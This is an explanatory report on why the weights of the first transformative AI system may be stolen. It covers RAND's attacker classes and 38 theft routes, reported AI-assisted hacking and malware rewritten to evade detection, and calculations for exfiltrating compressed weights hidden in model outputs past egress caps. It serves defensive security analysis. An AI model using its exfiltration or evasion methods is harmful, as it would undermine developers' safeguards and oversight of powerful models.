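# Why the first transformative AI system might not be secure

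## The argument and the terms it uses

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their day, mostly keep these files on guarded servers and sell access to the models over the internet. Since about 2022, a small group of people who work on AI security and policy have argued that a determined state could steal such a file. They think this may still be true when the file holds the first AI system able to transform the economy or the balance of power between countries. Their argument has five steps, some with much better evidence than others.

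### Model weights and why a theft is permanent

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that began as a government initiative, explains that developers set the weights by running an enormous number of examples through the network. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. The model's abilities come from this training rather than from instructions written by a programmer, and they are stored in the weights. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the resources for building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

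All that spending ends up in one file, the weights, which is why RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled them out in its study of how AI developers could protect themselves. RAND reasoned that a rival who wants to reproduce a model needs the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into it, while a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture, which is the plan of the layers and how they connect, is a much smaller secret that many employees know, and the thief might infer it from the weights anyway. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, the $78 million that OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Those are old figures for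 an old model, but the developer still pays for training once, and each use still costs a tiny fraction of that.

Someone who steals the file does not get the developer's chips or customers, or the knowledge of how to train the next model, which is in code and in engineers' heads.

Security engineers use the word exfiltration for moving data out of a protected system without permission. It is a better word than theft in one respect, since the owner still has the original and nothing is visibly missing. A developer may therefore learn of the loss late, or never. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argued that most attacks by states go undetected, and gave a reason for thinking so: most of the targets that appear in leaked records of the US National Security Agency never show up in public reports of break-ins. (Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at the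 AI company Anthropic until 2022 and then led Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.)

Even a developer that notices the theft has no way to take the copy back. A stolen bank card or password becomes useless once the bank or company stops accepting it, but stolen weights run on any suitable hardware. The developer can close accounts, fix a flaw in the version it hosts, or withdraw that version, and the stolen copy will still work. The thief can also duplicate it for the price of storage. RAND reported in 2024 that one leading model, and possibly a second, had already "irreversibly leaked".

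A stolen model loses value relative to newer models, because it stays the same while its developer builds better ones. This somewhat limits the harm from the theft of an ordinary model, but it helps much less if the model can do AI research, since the thief could use it to help develop its successor.

### Transformative AI and where the argument comes from

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Whether a system qualifies depends on these effects, not on how closely it resembles a human mind or how well it does on tests. Writers on this subject usually imagine AI having such effects by automating scientific and technical research, including research on AI.

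In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked what a company should do if it found itself close to building transformative AI. He called this the "deployment problem". The company's own system might cause a catastrophe if it moves too fast, but someone less careful may get there first if it moves too slowly. Security was one of several items in his essay. Careful developers gain nothing from their care if a careless one can take the weights, and he thought that preventing this might need security far beyond what a commercial firm would normally aim for.

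Earlier that year, Ladish and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, had written a post for the Effective Altruism Forum on how information security could help address the risks of advanced AI. One problem they discussed was how AI companies could defend themselves against states, which they said would take an extraordinary effort because the systems are so complex and involve so many people and suppliers. Ladish later recalled that he and one colleague were then Anthropic's entire security team, and that both did the job part time.

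Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known and bluntest version of the argument in June 2024, in a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He wrote that the leading American companies measured their security against ordinary start-ups, that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, and that engineers talked about their work at parties. Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected of these companies, had placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. This account is now dated, and some of the conditions were already changing when he wrote it. Anthropic's security team, for example, had grown from two people to a few dozen by February 2024. Aschenbrenner also wrote as an American who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but the argument does not depend on that allegiance,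 since Karnofsky worried about any actor less careful than the first developer, whatever its country.

### The five premises

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. The weights of a transformative system will be worth a top-priority effort by a capable state.
2. Defences against an effort of that kind take years to build.
3. Developers are behind, and competition discourages them from catching up.
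4. A thief could use the weights without the developer's safeguards.
5. Keeping the model unreleased does not remove the risk.

The claims about value, lead time and competition imply that a successful theft is likely enough to plan for, and the claim about safeguards implies that it would be dangerous. The claim about unreleased models implies that a developer can't avoid the risk by building the system and letting nobody outside use it. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

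How hard a state would try depends on its intentions, which have to be inferred from what states have gone after before and how the likely targets behave. In Ladish's account, the best state hackers can get into almost any target, but a good attack may use up a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars. States therefore have to choose their targets, and expensive military technology has been one of them. Chinese hackers took designs for the F-35 fighter, a programme on whose intellectual property alone the United States had, by Ladish's figure, spent more than $50 billion. AI companies seem to think that they are now targets too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes them recruiting from the intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. That is decent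 evidence of ordinary espionage, but weaker evidence that any state has made AI its first priority. In 2024 Aschenbrenner himself thought that China's leadership probably had not, which he called the saving grace, so the premise is a forecast that it will.

Estimates of how long the defences will take rest on engineering judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of defence, the highest meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Ladish said RAND's work suggested that some of the research needed for that level might take as long as five years, or until early 2029 counting from his talk in February 2024. He added that he could not tell whether this was right and would love it to be wrong. Situational Awareness gives no such figure, but Aschenbrenner also expected the work to take many years.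 He argued that protecting weights from states requires new hardware and a different data centre design, both of which need rounds of trial and correction. He also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was a real possibility by 2027 or 2028. On those dates, the defences would not be ready until after AGI had been built.

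Both dates are guesses, and either could be off by years. Money alone may not close the gap. Aschenbrenner quoted an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably still steal the weights after a full private crash programme, if it made this its top priority. One anonymous opinion is weak evidence, and it remains in dispute whether a company can reach this level of security at all without government backing.

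Outsiders can check whether developers are behind by reviewing their security. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that puts both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. They would stay behind for economic reasons. Ladish guessed that full protection might take a third of an AI company's budget, and called the result a "tragedy of the commons" because a company that pays for it falls behind competitors that don't. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a 10% slowdown might be ruinous for one company in a race, but that the country would gladly accept it from all of them if the alternative was losing the whole lead to theft.

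A good objection is that companies have every reason to guard the weights, which are the most valuable thing they own. Ladish partly agreed, and thought self-interest might carry companies to the third level and a few of them to the fourth. But a company weighs the cost of security against its own losses, and most of the harm from a stolen transformative system would fall on other people. A rule that bound every developer would change this calculation, because no company would fall behind its competitors by complying.

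The claim about safeguards is the easiest to test, and researchers have tested it. Some safeguards are separate from the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system a developer builds around it, which may include filters that block harmful requests and answers. A thief who takes only the weights does not get these filters. Other safeguards are in the weights, because developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Ladish's group removed this training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not stolen and was not very capable, but the experiment shows that someone who has a model's weights can remove safeguards from them. One kind of protection might remain in a stolen copy. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, and a model cannot provide information it never learned unless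 the thief trains it further.

Safeguards in the broader sense include the developer's own caution. Ladish observed that many plans for handling very capable AI depend on the developer testing slowly and watching its models closely. A government that had just stolen a model because it felt it was losing a race would be unlikely to continue those plans.

The remaining option is not to release the model. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer can deploy a system internally, for its own work, as well as to customers. A model in internal use still has to run on computers that employees can reach, and a model that does AI research would be very valuable to its developer even with no customers. Aschenbrenner said he was kept up at night by the possibility that someone would steal an automated AI researcher just before it set off a rapid run of further advances. Withholding the model does help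 somewhat. RAND observed that commercial models have to be available online nearly all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate them, and an unreleased model avoids that limit. The premise is therefore sound as worded, but a stronger premise, that secrecy makes no difference, would be false. Waiting also gives less careful rivals time to catch up, as Karnofsky described, which is part of the case for releasing a model in stages.

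### What "first" adds

Most of this argument would also apply to later transformative systems, but the first is harder to protect because its developer has had the least time to prepare. Strong security takes years to build, and the developer may not know what the model can do until late in training or afterward.

The first system is also the one most worth stealing. Its theft could wipe out the developer's entire lead, whereas a theft after several rivals have built their own systems would change much less. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gave a rough estimate that a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable room to make very powerful AI safe, and that a lead of a month or two would leave none.

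The lack of precedent is another reason the first transformative system might not be secure. Defenders learn a lot from attacks that succeed, but no company will yet have defended a model that a major power saw as decisive. Defending weaker models gives some practice, but only against opponents who have not been trying their hardest.

Two considerations count against this argument. A state cannot target a system that it has not heard of or whose importance it does not understand, and either is more likely with the first system than with any later one. There may also be no clear first system. If abilities grow in small steps from one model to the next, the developer can practice on a series of models as the stakes rise, which is about the best preparation it could hope for. But the company could not tell from any single step that its time to prepare had run out.

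## Who would steal model weights, and by what routes

Whether a developer can keep its weights from being stolen depends a great deal on who wants them. A defence that stops a hobbyist may not slow down an intelligence agency. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., May 2024), which defined the five levels of defence, is still the most detailed attempt to tell such attackers apart. It sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 routes to the weights, and estimates which class could use which route.

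### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

Each class is defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. RAND calls this operational capacity (OC) and pairs each class with a security level (SL) that should stop such operations.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
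| OC2 | One capable all-rounder | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
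| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The numbers are rough limits on a continuous scale, and each class has all the abilities of the ones below it. States back the operations in the top two classes, and can give their agents legal cover and intercept communications. Insiders are hard to place on this scale because a disgruntled senior researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has access to things an outsider would have to break into. RAND put insiders in OC3 because a developer has to spend about as much to defend against them as against a criminal syndicate.

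The classes describe operations, so one state can appear in two of them. RAND estimated that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Which class a developer faces therefore depends on how high a priority the state gives its model, and an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one. Public figures give some idea of states' overall capacity, but not of how much they would direct at one AI company. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

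RAND defines the security levels by result rather than by the measures used, so a system is at SL3 if it can probably stop OC3 attackers. An SL4 system can probably stop most standard state operations, but an SL5 system need only be one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. For every level, RAND also lists the minimum measures it thinks a developer would need, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet put all the SL5 measures in place. These lists are estimates, and a company can do everything on the SL3 list and still not be at SL3 if the estimate was wrong or attackers have improved since.

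### Nine kinds of route

Nevo and colleagues list 38 routes for stealing model weights, in nine categories. They included a route if they found a real case of its use or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. They included a few others because several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

Four of the categories are ordinary computer security. The first is running unauthorised code, in which an attacker exploits a software flaw to make a machine follow the attacker's commands. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. Routes in this category range from exploiting old flaws that the victim never patched to drawing on a standing supply of zero-days. China probably has such a supply, because Chinese law requires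 people who discover a flaw to tell the state before they tell the maker. RAND points out that defences that can withstand an attacker with two zero-days can fail against one with fifty.

Other attackers compromise credentials, which means they log in with a password, key or login session that belongs to a real employee. In 2022 a hacker got into Uber this way by deceiving staff with tailored messages. A more ambitious attacker can undermine the access control system, meaning the encryption and permissions that control who gets in. The CIA and German intelligence did this when they secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. The last of the four routes is to bypass the main security system through something its designers overlooked, such as a wrong setting or a spare copy. Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023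 because an access token gave more permission than intended. With weights, one worry is a forgotten checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training.

A fifth category is specific to AI. AI companies build quickly on large amounts of shared software, which RAND thought less secure than what most engineers are used to. In late 2022 someone slipped a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and it extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. RAND also includes two ways to copy a model just by using it. One is to work out the weights from the model's answers, and researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way. The other is distillation, training a new model on the old one's outputs.

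Two categories of attack involve getting physically close. The first, which RAND calls "nontrivial access to data or networks", covers tapping wires, attacking computers with no internet connection, and picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. The CIA once read an Egyptian cipher machine using microphones in an office below the embassy. The full weights are probably too large to leak through such signals, but the decryption key is not. The second category, unauthorised physical access, covers seven routes, more than any other, from planted USB sticks to armed assault. The 2008 infection of the US Department of Defense began with a USB device carrying malware in a car park on a military base in the Middle East. At the other extreme, soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

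In a supply chain attack, the attacker compromises a company or product that the real target relies on. Hackers who tampered with SolarWinds software used it to reach Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon. The ninth category is human intelligence, which means getting people to help the attacker. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because of her views about US policy in Central America, and she spied for it inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade. Recruiters can also hide whom they work for. RAND warns that a recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that helping would slow it down.

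These precedents show that each kind of route has worked somewhere. But few of the victims were AI developers, and because Nevo and colleagues were looking for successful attacks, their list doesn't show how often such attacks fail.

### How RAND matched routes to attackers

To estimate that, Nevo and colleagues asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each route, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a score of 5 means more than 80%, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. The published numbers are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Six of the 38 rows look like this:

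| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A standing supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Placing an agent as an employee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

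People write passwords on sticky notes and leave keys in public code, so even an amateur has a 40–60% chance of finding something useful, and a professional with a few weeks does no better. An amateur has almost no chance of compromising a supplier and a lone professional has little, but a criminal syndicate succeeds more often than not. By OC4, the chance of success is the same for both routes. A developer that secures its passwords and keys therefore does a lot to stop amateurs but very little to stop states, which can go through a supplier instead. RAND notes more generally that extra security against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

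RAND also uses the scores to assign defences to security levels, generally placing each defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that route. Developers should start dealing with exposed passwords at SL1, suppliers at SL2, and foreign agents applying for jobs only at SL4.

In the table, OC3 attackers get the top score on 2 of the 38 routes, OC4 attackers on 9, and OC5 attackers on 20, including all five human intelligence routes. Nine routes score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for states, so a company used to thinking about criminals would miss them. These include planting agents, buying influence over the company, and defeating specialised security hardware. (Nevo and colleagues count eight such routes in their text and about a dozen in their summary, but the table has nine.)

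A score of 5 means that a state's attack on a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defences has an 80% chance of getting the state closer to the weights, not an 80% chance of stealing them. If a theft needed three such steps in a row, each with an 80% chance and independent of the others, it would work about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An attacker with a 20% chance per attempt would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who notices one can prepare for the next, but even modest scores are not reassuring when an agency can keep trying.

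RAND thought its scores were more likely to be too low than too high. It had to work largely from known attacks, and states may be using methods that no outside expert knows about. It also assumed a foreign attacker working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to act against it at home would find it much harder to protect its weights.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about the four ordinary categories of computer security, which include stolen passwords, but their opinions varied widely on suppliers, spies and physical access. They also agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. They mostly accepted the defensive measures for SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and split much more deeply on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder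 an OC5 operation.

The reviews that Faisal described put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If the optimists are right, both companies are nearly safe against every attacker in the table, and most of the argument for worrying about the first transformative system fails. If the pessimists are right, years of work toward SL5 would add very little protection, and a developer that builds something worth a billion-dollar effort to steal should expect it to be stolen.

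The evidence suggests that strong security can fail but still makes attacks harder. The National Security Agency and the CIA have both lost collections of their own hacking tools, though both very likely took at least the precautions on RAND's SL3 list. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear site at Natanz got past the site's isolation, but only with considerable effort. RAND cites press reports that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside, and had to break into five suppliers first. That added difficulty matters when a state has to choose its targets.

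More interviews probably wouldn't settle the matter because, as Ladish argued, most state attacks never come to light. People with security clearances may have excellent reasons for pessimism that they can't share, and outsiders may be optimistic only because they don't know about these attacks. This leaves wide uncertainty about the attackers who matter most to the argument.

### Whether the classes still hold now that attackers have AI

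RAND described attackers by headcount, time and money. These were a fair guide to what attackers could do in 2024, but they are a worse one now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations in which hackers used the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, using stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a model. With Claude's help, the activist broke into at least four sites through a previously undocumented flaw, or zero-day, in the website software WordPress. RAND's table gives a lone professional a 20–40% chance of succeeding with a zero-day, and an amateur a lower chance.

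Another group, whose members spoke Chinese, included two undergraduates. It ran AI agents around the clock to search for flaws in the software of network and security appliances, and one of these processes found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. RAND cites a count by Google researchers of about 30 zero-days a year worldwide that defenders caught attackers using. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many zero-days in use go unnoticed and some of the group's finds may have been worthless. Still, RAND expected mainly states to have a large supply of zero-days.

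Criminals have also become faster. In one intrusion that Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, whereas RAND allowed several months for an operation of that class.

One case comes close to the theft of a frontier model. A Russian-speaking criminal group that used to attack hotel booking sites broke into the testing system of a company that supplies AI services and took API keys. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed. The group wanted to use the model and apparently did not try to take the weights, but it was still an OC3 group pursuing an unreleased model through suppliers.

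Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and it can only guess how the same people would have done without AI. It also sells the product, although a company gains little from publicizing that its product is useful to criminals. But none of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they may understate what the best AI can do for an attacker.

States are getting the same help from AI. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard, that used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until that product no longer detected it. A small group with AI may therefore now be able to do what a larger group could do in 2024 without having narrowed the gap with states.

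Official warnings from autumn 2026 describe a more ordinary change. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne worried that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale, but he did not think AI had created new ways to attack. As of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September. The agency attributed it to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

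American agencies have sounded at least as worried. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform both attack and defence within months. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The NCSC found nothing new while Anthropic described undocumented flaws, most likely because the two organisations were looking at different attackers. The NCSC was describing the bulk of incidents, in which AI helps people do familiar things to careless victims, and Anthropic had picked out the most inventive users it could find. The inventive users matter more to frontier developers, which are not careless. AI also helps these developers defend themselves. Horne noted that major suppliers were fixing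 hundreds of flaws in a single update, and attackers can no longer use those flaws against up-to-date systems.

Encryption may be a more serious case. RAND expected that only a few capable states could break the basic methods that protect data and logins, and gave even OC5 attackers no more than a 3 for this route. In early December 2026, The Record reported that American officials were urging a faster switch away from some cryptography because of unpublished discoveries. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Without the details, outsiders cannot tell who could exploit the discoveries or how soon. But developers rely on encryption to protect weights in storage and in transit, and to check who is requesting them. If AI makes such discoveries common, one of the hardest routes in RAND's table will become easier for anyone who learns of them.

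The five classes still work as definitions. RAND defined OC3 as operations about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for months, however many people are actually involved, so a student with good AI agents might now qualify. More people can now reach each class, so a developer should expect more attempts. But AI can raise a small group's capability only so far. Of the nine routes that RAND thought out of reach below OC4, at least five need soldiers, trained human agents, laboratory equipment or a great deal of money, none of which AI supplies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study of how to protect knowledge about training methods, keeps the same five classes and matches them to 44 routes.

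The 2024 scores are more out of date. RAND marked two of the password routes and all five in the AI category as likely to change very quickly. It did not mark zero-day discovery, which has changed strikingly since then. The lists of measures for each security level are based partly on those scores. If OC3 attackers can now do some of what only OC4 attackers could do in 2024, a company that met the SL3 standard then and has changed nothing since may no longer meet it.

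## How file size, bandwidth and detection limit a theft

An attacker who has reached a model's weights still has to get them out. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, noted that the only ways to do this are to carry the file out on a drive or send it through the data centre's internet connection. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that weights are far larger than what spies usually want, such as emails or source code, which can slip out among ordinary traffic. If little else needs to leave the servers that hold the weights, the developer can restrict outgoing traffic so much that sending them out takes weeks or years.

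### The basic calculation

The time a theft takes depends on three quantities:

time to exfiltrate = file size ÷ (compression ratio × usable bandwidth)

The compression ratio is how many times smaller the attacker can make the file before sending it. Usable bandwidth is the rate at which the attacker can send data out. It may be far below the connection's capacity, because a sudden large increase in traffic would attract attention.

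A model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each fills a 2-terabyte file. Sending the whole file out at 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second, it takes 23 days. An attacker who can compress the file tenfold needs only 2.3 days under the same cap.

A longer theft gives the defender more time to notice it. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the attacker's chance of getting through T days unnoticed is (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 5% daily chance, an attacker who needs 23 days succeeds about 31% of the time, and one who needs 2.3 days succeeds about 89% of the time. (The 5% is also only an illustration. Outsiders don't know the real figure, and the companies may not know it either.)

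### How small a thief can make the file

Companies compress their models to make them cheaper to run. But the compressed model has to run quickly for every customer without losing much quality, which has limited compression to roughly fourfold. A thief has to unpack the file only once, so they can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with some further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

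In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's weights could be compressed. They replaced the weights of two small open-weight models with coarse approximations, trained the compressed models a little, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
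|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion weights) | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam when it was shrunk 14-fold and then given repair training on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data used to train the original. It also became clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the exam score understates the damage. The larger model lost 5 points at a fivefold reduction and 22 points at an elevenfold one. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference, but this experiment isn't enough to tell.

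Brown and colleagues claim more than the table supports when they summarise their result as 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs". The highest ratios come from Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, which they approximated closely using 0.1 bits per weight, making it 160 times smaller. But they checked only how close the approximate weights were to the originals, and did not fully test how well the restored model worked. They take this as a sign that larger models are easier to compress. If so, size protects frontier models less than it seems to, but the evidence so far is indirect.

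These ratios also depend on how much the developer has already compressed the model. A model that runs at 4 bits per weight can't be shrunk by as large a factor, but the thief cares about the final size.

Brown and colleagues then estimated how compression would affect a theft from a service like the one that ran GPT-4. In their scenario the attacker controls the server from a distance and the defender inspects outgoing traffic. The attacker therefore has to hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through fake customer accounts. The time in days is

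T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the file in bits, E is the number of bits an average user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They write the compression ratio c as a fraction, such as 1/32, so here it multiplies the file size.

They assumed 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts a day (0.2% of 100 million users), a hidden share of up to a tenth, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With the highest values for accounts and hidden share, the formula gives these results:

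| What an average user receives per day | Time for the full file | Time if 32 times smaller | Chance of finishing unnoticed, full → compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days | 0.2% → 83% |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% → 99.6% |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | over 99% in both cases |

For a service that sends only text, compression cuts the time a theft takes from 16 years to about six months. Brown and colleagues describe a cut from months to days, which applies to a service that also sends images.

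The chances in the last column depend heavily on a guess about the daily chance of detection. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the compressed text-only theft would succeed about 15% of the time, not 83%. The formula also assumes this daily chance is the same however much the attacker sends, although 200,000 fake accounts must be harder to hide than 200. It also leaves out compressing the weights on the victim's own servers, which the defender might notice too.

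Brown and colleagues recommend a fairly simple precaution based on the difference between text and other media. The developer can keep the language model on servers that send out only text, and have other machines produce images and speech.

They also tested three ways of changing the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%, which hardly matters when compression gains a thief a factor of ten. Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times should not fit together. Brown and colleagues found a mathematical way to realign the pieces. This took little computation for a single layer, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

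They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can help only after a theft, and only if the owner can examine the stolen copy. It might expose a company that sold a stolen model, but probably not a state that ran one in secret.

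### Capping what leaves the data centre

A developer can do more about bandwidth than about compression. An egress cap limits how much data can leave a protected network. The cap has to cover the total over a day or longer, because intruders know how to get around a limit on single transfers. *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in MITRE's public ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques, lists one group that split its archives to stay under a 5-megabyte limit, and malware that sends data 2,048 bytes at a time.

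In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls, which limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, its security systems can block the traffic. The company hopes to lower the limits until even an attacker who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being noticed. It said the work had also forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other attacks.

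*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, goes further by requiring hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attack. The weights would stay in an enclave, an isolated group of machines in a single building, and any transfer too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. This could be expensive for the developer. Companies may want to train one model across several sites, which involves exchanging a lot of data, and such training may become infeasible, according to the draft.

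Caps on outgoing data are less effective when a service is busy. A token is about four bytes of text, so a model that writes a trillion tokens a day for customers sends out about 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the 2-terabyte file in the earlier example. Any cap that allows this much traffic also leaves room for the weights. An attacker who could use only a tenth of the traffic would have the whole file in five days.

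A core assumption of Greenblatt's proposal is that a company's best model would send out about as much data as its weights contain. In 2024, he gave about a 25% chance that caps on outgoing data could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He later became somewhat less hopeful because companies were moving toward smaller models. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, but this matters less because the developer doesn't have to send the reasoning to the user.

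Compression can help the defender too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. They used a second language model to predict the text, so predictable words took up little space. At that rate, a trillion tokens a day come to about 200 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the example's weights. But a thief who compresses the weights tenfold also needs to send only 200 gigabytes, so a day's traffic would again be enough to carry them.

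They also tried a much narrower channel, in which a weaker model asks a powerful model questions, receives only ten yes-or-no answers, and writes the reply. Depending on the test, the weaker model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved. However, most of the improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work. It was also tested answering its own questions, and did almost as well as when the powerful model answered them, even though the powerful model had been given the correct solutions. On a test of school maths, it recovered 19% of such problems by itself and 23% with the powerful model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%. A developer could not yet sell most of a frontier model's abilities through a channel this narrow.

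Caps suit an unreleased model better. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and uses the model internally. The model may still write a great deal, but its output goes to other machines on a network with no outside connection. A thief who got the weights past the enclave's cap would still have to get them out of that network. Caps are therefore most promising for the systems that worry people most, provided the company does not also offer them to millions of customers.

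### Checking answers for hidden weights

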